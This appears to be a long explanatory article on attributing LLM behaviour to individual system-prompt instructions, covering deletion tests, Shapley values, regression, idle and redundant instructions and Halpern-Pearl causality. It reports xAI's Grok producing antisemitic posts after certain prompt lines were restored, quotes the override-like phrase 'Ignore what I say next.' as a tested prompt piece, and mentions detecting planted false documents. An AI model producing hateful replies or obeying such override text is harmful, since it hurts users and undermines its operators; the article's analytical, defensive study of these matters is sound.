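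ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the original response, although the runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the response. In a comparison in *SelfCite* (2025), increasing the number of runs from 32 to 256 raised ContextCite's average citation quality score from 64.3 to 68.9 out of 100. That score measures whether the cited passages support the text, but not whether they caused it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues later trained a method that uses the model's attention weights to predict the effects of deletions, with similar quality and much less computation.

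### Shapley values

The effect of an instruction can depend on which others are present. Suppose the owner splits instruction 4 into two lines, "Send questions about cost to the shop's telephone line" and "The telephone line is 01 23 45 67 89". She measures how often replies contain the number with each combination of the two, leaving the rest of the prompt alone. These rates are invented:

| Lines in the prompt | Replies that contain the number |
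|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| "Send questions…" only | 0% |
| "The telephone line is…" only | 30% |
| Both | 98% |

Leave-one-out credits the first line with 98 − 30 = 68 points and the second with 98 − 0 = 98. These add up to 166 points, but the two lines together raised the rate by only 98. Testing each line in isolation credits them with 0 and 30, which add up to far less than 98. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same weakness of isolation with a model that concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie. One text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, so neither text is enough by itself.

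The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each instruction adds over every order in which the instructions could be put into the prompt. "Send questions…" adds nothing when it is put in first and 68 points when it is put in second, so its Shapley value is 34. The line with the number adds 30 points when it is put in first and 98 when it is put in second, so its value is 64. The two values add up to 98, the full increase.

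For $n$ instructions, let $v(\mathcal{R})$ be the result when the prompt contains only the instructions in $\mathcal{R}$. It could be the rate of the target property or the probability of the original reply. The Shapley value of instruction $c_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\mathcal{R} \subseteq X \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|\mathcal{R}|!\,(n - |\mathcal{R}| - 1)!}{n!} \left[ v(\mathcal{R} \cup \{c_i\}) - v(\mathcal{R}) \right]$$

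The bracket is what $c_i$ adds to one set of other instructions, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that set comes before $c_i$.

Seven instructions have 128 subsets, so the owner could calculate the values exactly. For 98 sentences, the number of subsets has 30 digits, so experimenters have to estimate the values. They usually add the sentences to the prompt one at a time in a random order and record how much each one changes the result. They then repeat this with new orders and average each sentence's changes. Fifty orders of 98 sentences take about 4,900 calls.

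An alternative called Kernel SHAP estimates the same values from a regression like ContextCite's, but gives the most weight to runs whose prompts are nearly full or nearly empty. With seven instructions, a prompt that contains one of them counts ten times as much as a prompt that contains three. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two methods and found more influential sources with ContextCite's equal weights, especially when they had few runs.

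Wang and colleagues reduce the number of model calls by searching in groups. To find the five most important of 200 texts, they would start with ten groups of 20, score each group as if it were a single text, discard the lower-scoring half and split the remaining groups in two. Reaching single texts takes about six rounds of ten groups, so with one random order per round the search needs about 60 calls instead of 200. In one question-answering dataset, the full method found 89 per cent of the false documents that attackers had planted. With instructions, two opposing lines in the same group may cancel out, and the search could then discard both.

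They also argue that averaging over all orders can hide an important text. A text that matters only alongside a partner adds nothing in the orders where the partner comes later, and those zeros lower its average. They propose averaging only the largest changes, for example the top 20 per cent. This makes such texts easier to find, but the scores no longer add up to the total effect.

A Shapley value isn't the right number for every purpose. If the owner wants to know what will happen when she deletes "Send questions…" from her prompt, she needs the leave-one-out result, which is a fall of 68 points. The Shapley value of 34 also includes the instruction's effect in a prompt that doesn't give the telephone number, and she has no plans to use that prompt.

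### Testing every combination

When a prompt has few enough pieces, an experimenter can test every combination and summarise the results with regression. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this for the question "3+2=" with two open models, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They placed at most one of seven opening texts (six instructions and a meaningless underscore) before the question. They also included any selection from ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, which makes $8 \times 2^{10} = 8{,}192$ prompts.

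For each prompt they recorded the probability that the next token was "5", divided by its probability after the bare question. A score of 2 therefore means that the prompt doubled the chance of an immediate correct answer. They fitted

$$y_k = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_{i,k} + e_k$$

where $y_k$ is the score of prompt $k$, $x_{i,k}$ is 1 if the prompt contains piece $i$ and 0 if not, and $e_k$ is the error. The coefficient $\beta_i$ estimates how much the piece raises or lowers the score on average. Some of the coefficients were:

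| Piece of the prompt | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +0.05 | −3.06 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +0.07 | −2.93 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| "2+3=5" | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.59 | −0.14 |

The expert instruction barely affected Mistral but greatly reduced GPT-OSS's chance of answering "5" immediately. GPT-OSS may still have got the sum right, because the score covers only the next token, and a model playing an expert may well begin with a sentence of explanation.

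The two addition instructions show that an instruction can affect the output without being followed. Telling the models to add by subtracting made "5" more likely, nearly as much as the correct instruction did for Mistral and about half as much for GPT-OSS. A removal test would find that both instructions had an effect. But a model that followed the false one would have answered "1", so following it can't explain why "5" became more likely. The mention of addition may have been enough to cause the increase.

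The regression accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76 per cent in GPT-OSS's, but it can be badly wrong about a particular prompt. The bare question has a score of exactly 1 by definition, yet the fitted model predicts 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. Part of the problem is that the pieces interact. When Lauziere and colleagues allowed for combinations of up to four worked sums, the regression accounted for 85 and 80 per cent of the variation. Two wrong sums together usually did less harm than their separate effects added up.

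Shapley values also agreed closely with the coefficients, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.997. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because when an experiment includes every combination, both measures average the same differences, with different weights. The study also covers only a single sum, so it is better evidence about the method than about how instructions usually behave.

The method would suit the bookshop, even with a commercial model that provides no probabilities. The owner could draw six replies from each of the 128 versions of her prompt. This would give her 768 replies, slightly fewer than leave-one-out would need, and she could compare the 384 with a given instruction to the 384 without it. That would roughly halve the margin of error, from about 0.14 to 0.07. However, she would measure each instruction's average effect across 64 versions of the rest of the prompt, most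 of which she would never use.

### Two investigations by developers

xAI used removal tests to explain Grok's antisemitic posts on X in July 2025. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. The company said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

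Before xAI's statement, PolitiFact had pointed to other instructions in Grok's public system prompt, which told it to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Those instructions seem more likely causes than the request to match a post's tone, but that request could do a lot of harm in a thread full of hate speech. If xAI's results are right, they are a good example of why prompts need to be tested as well as read.

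It is hard to judge whether they are right, because the statement doesn't report how often Grok's replies were offensive with and without each line. The passage about the ablations, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, also omits the number of runs and the posts that xAI used as tests. It doesn't make clear whether each line was harmful by itself or only in combination with the others. xAI also said that the lines had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging. Deleting a line can show that it made a difference, but explaining how requires other evidence.

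The day after the apology, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The two explanations are compatible, since the three lines may have set off the behaviour in a model that was already prone to it.

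Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for weeks that the quality of its work had fallen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces the complaints to three changes, two of which did not involve instructions. The third added a line to the system prompt to make the assistant less wordy. The line limited text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

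Anthropic tested the line for several weeks, found no loss of quality in its evaluations, and released the change on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, it deleted lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its release of 20 April.

The 3 per cent figure is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or the number of evaluations that showed no drop, and the worst of many results can look bad by chance. The drop was similar in two models, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic also says that the line was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might have been harmless in the prompt used a month earlier.

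An instruction can therefore seem to have no effect on one set of tests and have a clear effect on another. The bookshop's refund instruction would seem to do nothing in any test where nobody complains, so the owner has to include customers who do. She should also check properties that an instruction was never meant to affect, since a limit on length, for example, made Claude Code's programming worse. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep deleting lines to learn what each one does.

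### Where deletion misleads

Deleting part of a prompt can leave text unlike the model's usual input. If the output then changes, the cause may be the strangeness of the new text rather than the loss of the deleted part. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often deletion leaves unnatural text, using 200 short texts from film reviews. They removed between 10 and 50 per cent of the words, starting with those an attribution method ranked most important. They counted the result as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 per cent of the original texts.

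For a version of Google's Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, between 20 and 81 per cent of the shortened texts were unnatural, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the words with placeholders raised this to 93 per cent or more. For a copy of Gemma trained only to classify the reviews, the rates were below 3 per cent for all of these changes. Most assistants are closer to the version trained to follow instructions.

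Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose rewriting the text instead. A second language model fills the gaps with words that read naturally but should push the first model towards a different answer. Between 1 and 11 per cent of the resulting texts were unnatural. The method takes more computation, and they acknowledge that the second model may change the answer by exploiting a quirk of the first. For instructions, it also changes what is measured, since the owner would be comparing the length limit with whatever replaced it rather than with no limit.

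The problem is probably smaller when removing whole instructions than when removing scattered words, because a list of five rules reads as naturally as a list of six. But random deletion, as in ContextCite, removes half the pieces on average and sometimes nearly all of them. If the shortest versions of her prompt produce odd replies, the owner can delete fewer lines at a time.

Deleting an instruction also moves the remaining text, and if the model gives more weight to text in certain positions, the replies may change for that reason alone. Besides filling the gap with neutral text, the owner could repeat the test with her instructions in several orders, and trust an effect more if it appears in all of them.

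References between instructions are a more serious problem, because deleting one line can change the meaning of another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie. Suppose the owner had written instruction 4 as "Send questions about them to the shop's telephone line", with "them" meaning the prices in instruction 3. Deleting instruction 3 would make "them" unclear, and the model might stop giving out the telephone number. She would then attribute that change to the loss of the ban on prices, when it came from the damage to instruction 4.

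She can prevent this by replacing "them" with "prices" before she starts, as long as she checks that the new wording produces much the same replies as the old. If two lines can't be separated, she can delete them together and treat them as one instruction. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did something similar with short documents, keeping a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remained.

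A linear model assumes that each instruction has the same effect whatever else is in the prompt, and the two telephone lines show how this assumption can fail. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems when several sources contain the same information, since the response may change only when all of them are removed. They recommend testing the fitted model on a few random deletions held out from fitting. If it predicts their effects badly, the experimenter shouldn't trust the scores.

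More runs won't solve this if the fitted model is too simple. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of a sparse linear fit levelled off as runs were added, because it can't represent combinations. An earlier method, SPEX, could find them but needed about 20,000 runs for 100 pieces of text. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the results of random deletions and then reads the important combinations off the trees. Its predictions were about 20 per cent more accurate than the linear fit's.

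Even so, a tenth of 20,000 runs is 2,000, and the experiments used words, sentences and image patches rather than instructions. For a long system prompt, it may be more practical to start with a linear fit, then test every combination of the few instructions with the largest scores and any others that seem related to them.

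## How can an instruction be obeyed and still have made no difference?

If the bookshop owner deletes an instruction and the replies stay the same, she still doesn't know why it made no difference. Another instruction may have been enough on its own, as with the two requests for French. But an instruction can also be idle, or partly idle, when nothing else in the prompt duplicates it. The table gives four ways this can happen, using instructions the owner might add.

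| Why the instruction seems to work but doesn't | Bookshop example | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does this by default | "Be polite" | Delete it. The replies are just as polite. |
| The model ignores it and complies by chance | "Name the paperback before the hardback", when the model picks the order at random | Ask for the reverse order. The paperback still comes first half the time. |
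| Any extra line has the same effect | "Be concise" shortens the replies | Replace it with "The shop opened in 1987." The replies are just as short. |
| Its condition hasn't arisen | "Offer a refund if the customer complains" | Send a complaint, with and without the instruction. |

In the third case, the instruction "Be concise" is only partly idle. Deleting it makes the replies longer, so including it makes a difference, even though its content has no effect.

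### What the model does by default

If 98 per cent of replies are polite without "Be polite", the instruction can't raise the rate by more than two points. In general, if a property appears at a rate $q$ without an instruction, the instruction can add at most $1 - q$. With 100 runs of each prompt, the margin of error here would be nearly three points, which is too large to distinguish an instruction that made every reply polite from one that had no effect.

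Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, ran a removal test on the answer format of multiple-choice questions. The original prompt instructed the model to pick the correct option and respond with only its label. They deleted this instruction and kept the question and the options. They tested 17 open models on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and labelled the options with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label.

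| Option labels | Average change in accuracy without the instruction | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | −5.71 points | −36.00 to +14.59 |
| Numbers | −1.87 points | −7.44 to +2.87 |
| Roman numerals | −10.84 points | −41.64 to +2.23 |

The instruction made the least difference when the permitted labels were numbers, probably because many of these models answer with numbers by default. On a harder version of the test, models given the instruction used a permitted label in 99 per cent of answers when the labels were numbers, 51 per cent when they were letters and 44 per cent when they were Roman numerals. Many models kept answering with numbers when told to use something else.

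These changes in accuracy reflect format as well as knowledge, since a model that wrote the right answer as a sentence would score zero. The models could still infer the format from the labels, which stayed in the prompt.

Removing the instruction changed accuracy for letters substantially in some models, although the average change was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell by 36 points for OLMo-2 32B and rose by nearly 15 for a small Qwen model. The average change for numbers was smaller but significant, because most models' accuracy changed slightly in the same direction. The bookshop owner uses one model, so she needs the result for that model.

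### Asking for something unusual

Compliance is much better evidence that the model acted on an instruction when the instruction asks for something the model wouldn't do by default. Suppose a model that acts on an instruction always complies, while one that ignores it complies at its default rate $q$. A single compliant reply then multiplies the odds that the model acted on the instruction by $1/q$. For "Be polite", with $q = 0.98$, the factor is 1.02, so a polite reply is almost no evidence. For "Sign every reply 'Dorothea'", with $q = 0.001$, the factor is 1,000.

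*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* uses this idea to test five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The standard instructions asked for the correct option in a multiple-choice test, the true sentiment of a text, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. The non-standard ones asked for an incorrect option, the opposite sentiment, or twice the answer. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, and the researchers tried three wordings of each instruction.

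Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. Let $y$ be the original correct answer, and let $\hat{y}^{s}$ and $\hat{y}^{ns}$ be the model's answers under the standard and non-standard instructions. The rate is

$$\text{IFFR} = \frac{\left|\{\hat{y}^{s} = y\} \cap \{\hat{y}^{ns} = y\}\right|}{\left|\{\hat{y}^{s} = y\}\right|}$$

In words, it takes the questions the model got right under the standard instruction and counts how often it gave the same answer after being told not to. These are the rates on three of the nine datasets, in per cent:

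| Parameters | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of financial news | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

Under the standard instruction, the smallest model classified 93 per cent of the financial news correctly and the largest 99 per cent, so both seemed to follow it. But when told to give the opposite sentiment, the smallest model still almost always gave the true one. For that model, the word "correctly" in one of the standard instructions can hardly have mattered. The request to classify the sentiment may have mattered, since it appeared in both versions.

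A low failure rate doesn't prove that a model followed the instruction, because any answer other than the original one counts as success. A model that chose among four options at random would avoid the correct one three times out of four. In arithmetic, a model told to double the answer could avoid the original one by miscalculating. The 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems in the MultiArith set under the standard instruction, so its failure rate of 21.5 per cent is weak evidence either way.

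Wording also had a large effect on some models. The 9-billion-parameter model's rate of 57.3 per cent for financial news is an average over three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. The model must have usually followed at least one wording and rarely followed another, so an instruction that seems to have no effect may only need rewording.

Replacing an instruction with its opposite, such as "Be polite" with "Be rude", can't show that the original instruction made a difference. The largest model nearly always gave the opposite sentiment when instructed to, but it would probably have given the true sentiment even without an instruction to be correct.

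### Compliance by chance

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to put a carrot on a plate. The instruction told it to grasp the green end in half the episodes and the orange end in the other half, so a robot that ignored which end was named would still comply about half the time.

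Five publicly available models completed the task in 66 of 120 episodes. They grasped the requested end in 36 of those 66, or 55 per cent, which is about what chance would produce. But someone who watched only one of the 36 would have seen a robot do exactly what the instruction asked.

In another task, a transparent barrier blocked one side of the carrot. The camera images didn't show it, so the robot had to rely on the instruction to know which side was open. The same models completed the task in 17 of 120 episodes, but the gripper passed over the barrier every time. The models may have ignored the instructions in both tasks and complied in the first only because one of its two likely outcomes always matched the instruction. But the barrier task also required more precise movement, so the robots may have been unable to follow that instruction.

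For a property that varies at random, reversing an instruction is a more sensitive test than deleting it. If the model follows "Name the paperback before the hardback", deleting the instruction should reduce the share of replies that name the paperback first from nearly 100 per cent to about 50, and asking for the hardback first should reduce it to nearly zero. If the model ignores the instruction, the share will stay near 50 per cent in all three cases.

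### When any sentence would do

A neutral-sentence control, like the line about 1987, tests whether an instruction's effect comes from its content.

Park and colleagues used this control in an experiment on corrections. They collected 684 episodes in which the five public models had failed. For each failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the video and wrote a short correction, such as an instruction to lower the gripper further before closing it. In a check of 50 corrections across all the models in the study, 44 identified the cause of the failure. The researchers then reran each episode from the same starting position under several conditions:

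| What changed in the rerun | Failed episodes that now succeeded |
|---|---|
| New random seed, no added sentence | 20.9% |
| Neutral sentence, original seed | 19.7% |
| Correction, original seed | 10.2% |
| Correction with its advice reversed, original seed | 8.2% |

The neutral sentence asked the robot to follow the task instruction and make sure to succeed, but gave no advice about how to move. Each of the five models recovered more episodes with this sentence than with the real corrections, and together they recovered nearly twice as many.

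This doesn't show that encouraging a robot helps it, because a new seed with no extra sentence did slightly better. The researchers had selected episodes that failed with a particular seed, so almost any change gave the robot a fresh attempt, and about a fifth of fresh attempts succeeded. Rerunning the original prompt with the original seed would presumably have repeated the failures. In a removal test, the neutral sentence would therefore appear to have turned about 135 failures into successes, even though its content probably made no difference.

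The corrections did worse than a fresh attempt, probably because something in their text made success less likely. The choice of seed doesn't explain the result, since the corrections recovered only 10.8 per cent with the new seed. Adding a sentence doesn't explain it either, because the neutral sentence was about as long as a typical correction. But reversing the advice made little difference, and none of the five models showed a statistically significant gap between the two versions, so there is little sign that the robots used the advice.

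The robots' movements also suggest that the corrections had little effect. Park and colleagues compared each robot's path under a correction with its path under the reversed correction. The difference between the two paths matched the requested directions in 53.5 per cent of 581 episodes, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

The result is specific to these models. The researchers also trained versions of the same five models on the original task instructions alone. In these versions, the neutral sentence recovered 6.3 per cent of failures, the corrections 5.9 per cent and a new seed 13.1 per cent, so adding any sentence seems to have done harm. The researchers trained another set on sentences that described each stage of the movement. The robots then moved in the requested directions in 84 per cent of episodes, but the corrections recovered 12.1 per cent of failures, against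 11.8 per cent for the neutral sentence. The corrections clearly affected how these robots moved but had no clear advantage over the neutral sentence in producing success.

Selecting successes creates the opposite problem. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* starts with problems that a model has solved and adds constraints that the model's answer already met, such as including a word it had used. In a test with up to 16 required words, models satisfied the constraints over 94 per cent of the time on average but solved only 84 per cent of the problems. An instruction can therefore change little about the behaviour it asks for and still affect whether the model solves the problem.

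Some of that loss would probably have occurred with any change to the prompt. Researchers retested six models on mathematics problems the models had already solved. The models solved an average of 89.4 per cent again when the researchers added five constraints, and 94.6 per cent when they lengthened the problems by the same amount without adding constraints. The researchers call the loss from lengthening negligible, but it is about half of the total. The remaining loss of about five points is better evidence that the constraints themselves interfered.

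### Idle now and useless always

A test of the refund instruction needs customers who complain, and a random sample of messages may include very few. Suppose one customer in 500 complains, and the instruction raises the share of complaints that get a refund offer from 10 to 95 per cent. Its average effect across all customers is

$$\frac{1}{500} \times (0.95 - 0.10) = 0.0017$$

A sample of 1,000 ordinary messages would contain about two complaints. If the owner instead wrote 100 complaints and ran the model on each one with and without the instruction, she would see the effect immediately.

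Real prompts often contain instructions whose conditions rarely arise. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied the files of standing instructions that software developers write for coding agents. They produced automatic checks for 4,123 instructions and looked for commits (saved changes to the code) to which each instruction applied. They found none for 2,070 of the instructions, about half. Only 18 of the 48 security instructions applied to any commit.

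An instruction that never applied can easily be counted as obeyed. Voria and colleagues found that 62 per cent of their checks reported compliance when given a commit that touched no relevant files, because the checks looked for violations and found none. They excluded these cases, but their filter considered only file types, so a rule about naming functions could still pass on a commit that added no functions. Of the instructions that had a relevant commit, agents followed 54 per cent every time. Voria and colleagues didn't test the agents with any of these instructions removed, so some of that compliance may have been default behaviour.

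An instruction that has no effect in ordinary use may still be worth keeping. "Be polite" may make no difference until a customer swears at the assistant. It may also start to matter if the owner changes models, since defaults vary so much between models. She should test it again after changing models, and include some difficult customers in the test.

Keeping an instruction can also do harm, as it did with the Claude Code length limit. If the refund instruction spoiled one ordinary reply in 50, it would spoil about ten replies for every complaint, which may be too many to justify a refund offer. The owner might accept that much harm from an instruction to give emergency contacts to a customer who says she is in danger, even if no customer ever says so.

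## What if two instructions would each have been enough?

The bookshop's assistant still leaves the price out of its reply if the owner deletes only instruction 3, which forbids prices, or only instruction 4, which sends questions about cost to the telephone line. Each removal test suggests that the deleted instruction has no effect. But if she trusts both results and deletes both instructions to shorten her prompt, the assistant will start quoting prices.

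Philosophers call this overdetermination, when two causes are present and either alone would have produced the effect. It is probably common in prompts, because people repeat the rules they care about, and customers sometimes ask for what the shop has already asked for, as with the two requests for French.

### Either is enough, or it takes both

Let $N$ be 1 if the reply contains no price and 0 if it contains one. Let $a$ be 1 if instruction 3 is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and let $b$ record the same for instruction 4. For simplicity, assume that each version of the prompt always gives the same result and a price appears when both instructions are removed. Since either instruction alone is enough to keep prices out of the reply, $N = \max(a, b)$.

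Suppose the owner had instead banned prices indirectly, with the lines "Never disclose category B information" and "Category B information means prices". Neither line alone keeps prices out, because the ban doesn't mention prices and the definition doesn't forbid anything. If $a$ and $b$ stand for these two lines, $N = \min(a, b)$.

| Score for each instruction | Either is enough | It takes both |
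|---|---|---|
| Removal: the loss when it alone goes | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Isolation: the gain when it alone is present | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Weight in a linear model | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values are the same whether either instruction is enough alone or both are needed. If either is enough, the first instruction added to the prompt contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each instruction's average over the two orders is one half in both cases.

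A linear model fitted to all four combinations has the same problem. The best fits are

$$\max(a, b) \approx \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b \qquad\qquad \min(a, b) \approx -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

The two fits differ only in the constant, which isn't part of any instruction's score. Adding a term for the product $ab$ makes both fits exact. They become $a + b - ab$ for the redundant pair and $ab$ for the pair where both instructions are needed. The coefficient of $ab$ is −1 for the redundant pair and +1 for the other, so a regression that includes pair terms separates the two cases.

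The difference matters when the owner wants prices back, because she has to delete both instructions 3 and 4, while deleting either of the category B lines is enough.

### Telling four cases apart

Removal and isolation tests together can identify an instruction's role. With two instructions, isolating one means deleting the other, so the owner needs only four versions of her prompt: one with both instructions, one with each alone, and one with neither. Suppose the property is present with both and absent with neither. Each instruction then has one of four roles:

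| Role of the instruction | Without it, the property is… | With it but not the other, the property is… |
|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | absent | present |
| Redundant | present | present |
| Jointly needed | absent | absent |
| Idle | present | absent |

The version with neither instruction is essential, because it shows what the model does by default.

With three or more instructions, the table can be wrong. Suppose the prompt contains instruction 3 as well as the two category B lines. Deleting "Category B information means prices" changes nothing, because instruction 3 still forbids prices. Isolating that line doesn't keep prices out either, because a definition forbids nothing. The table therefore classes it as idle, but if the owner deleted instruction 3, she would need both category B lines to keep prices out.

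Every instruction can appear to have no effect when tested one at a time. For example, a prompt might contain three mild hints, such as "Customers dislike talk of money", any two of which are enough to keep prices out. Deleting one hint changes nothing because the other two remain, and one hint alone is too weak to stop a price from appearing. The owner would find the effect only by deleting two hints together. She could test all 21 pairs of her seven instructions, but a prompt of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs.

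Chancy outputs blur the table in a different way. Suppose these are the rates for instructions 3 and 4:

| Instructions in the prompt | Replies without a price |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Instruction 3 only | 90% |
| Instruction 4 only | 70% |
| Both | 97% |

Deleting instruction 4 lowers the rate by 7 points. With 100 runs of each prompt, the margin of error is almost as large, so a removal test could easily miss the effect. The same instruction raises the rate by 65 points on its own, which would be easy to detect.

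Neither instruction fits a single row, because its role varies from reply to reply. To estimate how much, we can imagine 100 occasions, each with a definite outcome under each version of the prompt, and assume that adding an instruction never brings a price back. On its own, instruction 3 keeps out a price that would otherwise appear on 85 occasions, and instruction 4 does so on 65. Together they do so on 92, so they must overlap on at least 58 occasions (85 + 65 − 92) and at most 65. This means that either instruction would have been enough for between 58 and 65 of the 97 replies without a price. For the others, only one of them worked, or it took both, or the model would have left the price out anyway. We can't tell from the rates which case applies to the reply the customer received.

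### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

When either instruction was enough, did each of them cause the price to be missing, or did neither? The most influential formal answer is in *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They accept that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual circumstances, and ask whether it would in different ones. They exclude circumstances that interfere with how the cause actually produced the effect.

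An instruction is an actual cause of a property if it meets three conditions. First, the instruction and the property were both present. Second, the rest of the situation can be altered so that the property is present with the instruction and absent without it. Third, the stated cause includes nothing unnecessary, so "instruction 3 and the refund instruction" doesn't count as a cause when instruction 3 alone would be enough.

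The formal version needs a causal model $M$, which is a list of variables with an equation for each, and a context, which fixes everything in the background. Capital letters stand for groups of variables, small letters for their values, and $E$ for the effect. The notation $[W = w]\,E$ means that, in this model and context, $E$ would hold if someone set the variables $W$ to the values $w$. An asterisk marks the values that variables actually had, and $\neg E$ means that $E$ does not hold. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out the original definition of 2001 alongside its successors. In the original, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $E$ if:

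- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $E$ are both true.
- **AC2.** The variables divide into two groups, $Z$ (which includes $X$) and $W$, and there are values $x'$ and $w$ for which
  - (a) $[X = x',\; W = w]\;\neg E$, and
  - (b) $[X = x,\; W = w,\; Z' = z^*]\;E$, whichever part $Z'$ of $Z$ we choose to hold at its actual values.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of $X$ satisfies AC1 and AC2.

To apply this to instruction 3, we put instruction 4 in $W$ and set it to "absent". A price then appears without instruction 3, which satisfies (a), but does not appear with it, which satisfies (b). So instruction 3 is a cause, and by the same argument so is instruction 4. In this simple case, the definition amounts to an isolation test.

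The original definition of a cause allows too many alterations. Suppose the prompt contains instruction 3 and a line defining category B, but no ban on disclosing category B information. The line clearly has no effect on the output. But if we add the ban and delete instruction 3, the price's absence depends on the line, so the line counts as a cause. Halpern describes a counterexample of this form, due to Hopkins and Pearl, in which one man loads a gun that nobody fires and a prisoner dies from another man's shot. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision requires the effect to persist even when only some of the alterations are made. If we delete instruction 3 without adding the ban, the price reappears in the output, so the line no longer counts as a cause.

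The modified definition of 2015 is stricter. It replaces AC2 with a single condition: for some group of variables $W$, held at their actual values $w^*$, and some values $x'$,

$$[X = x',\; W = w^*]\;\neg E$$

We may now hold other variables at their actual values, but we may not change them. Instruction 4 was in the prompt, so it has to stay there when we delete instruction 3, and the price is still missing. Instruction 3 is therefore not a cause by itself. Deleting both instructions brings the price back, but deleting only one doesn't, so the two together are a cause and each is part of it.

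When both lines are needed, as with the category B lines, deleting either one brings the price back, so each line is a cause under every version of the definition. The modified definition therefore distinguishes pairs in which both lines are needed from pairs in which either is enough, and the original doesn't. Halpern sees merit in each result and admits that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right. The modified version is more useful to the bookshop owner, because each cause it identifies is a set of lines whose removal changes the reply.

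Whether each instruction counts as a cause also depends on how finely she describes what happened. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest, and under the modified definition they are parts of a joint cause. If the causal model also records whether the lightning, the match or the combination started the fire, each is a cause by itself. Similarly, either instruction would have kept the price out of the reply "We don't quote prices here, but you can ring us", but the wording reflects both.

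### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the effect depended on a given cause, the cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}$$

and anything that isn't a cause gets zero. They use the original definition of cause, and their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes was decisive and has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6.

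When instructions 3 and 4 are redundant, it takes one change (deleting one of them) to make the missing price depend on the other, so each has responsibility ½. Each category B line has responsibility 1, because the missing price already depends on it. Responsibility therefore distinguishes the two kinds of pair, which Shapley values can't do. Unlike Shapley values, responsibilities needn't add up to the total effect. Adding backups also lowers responsibility. If the customer had written "Please don't tell me the price", there would be three sufficient instructions, each with responsibility ⅓.

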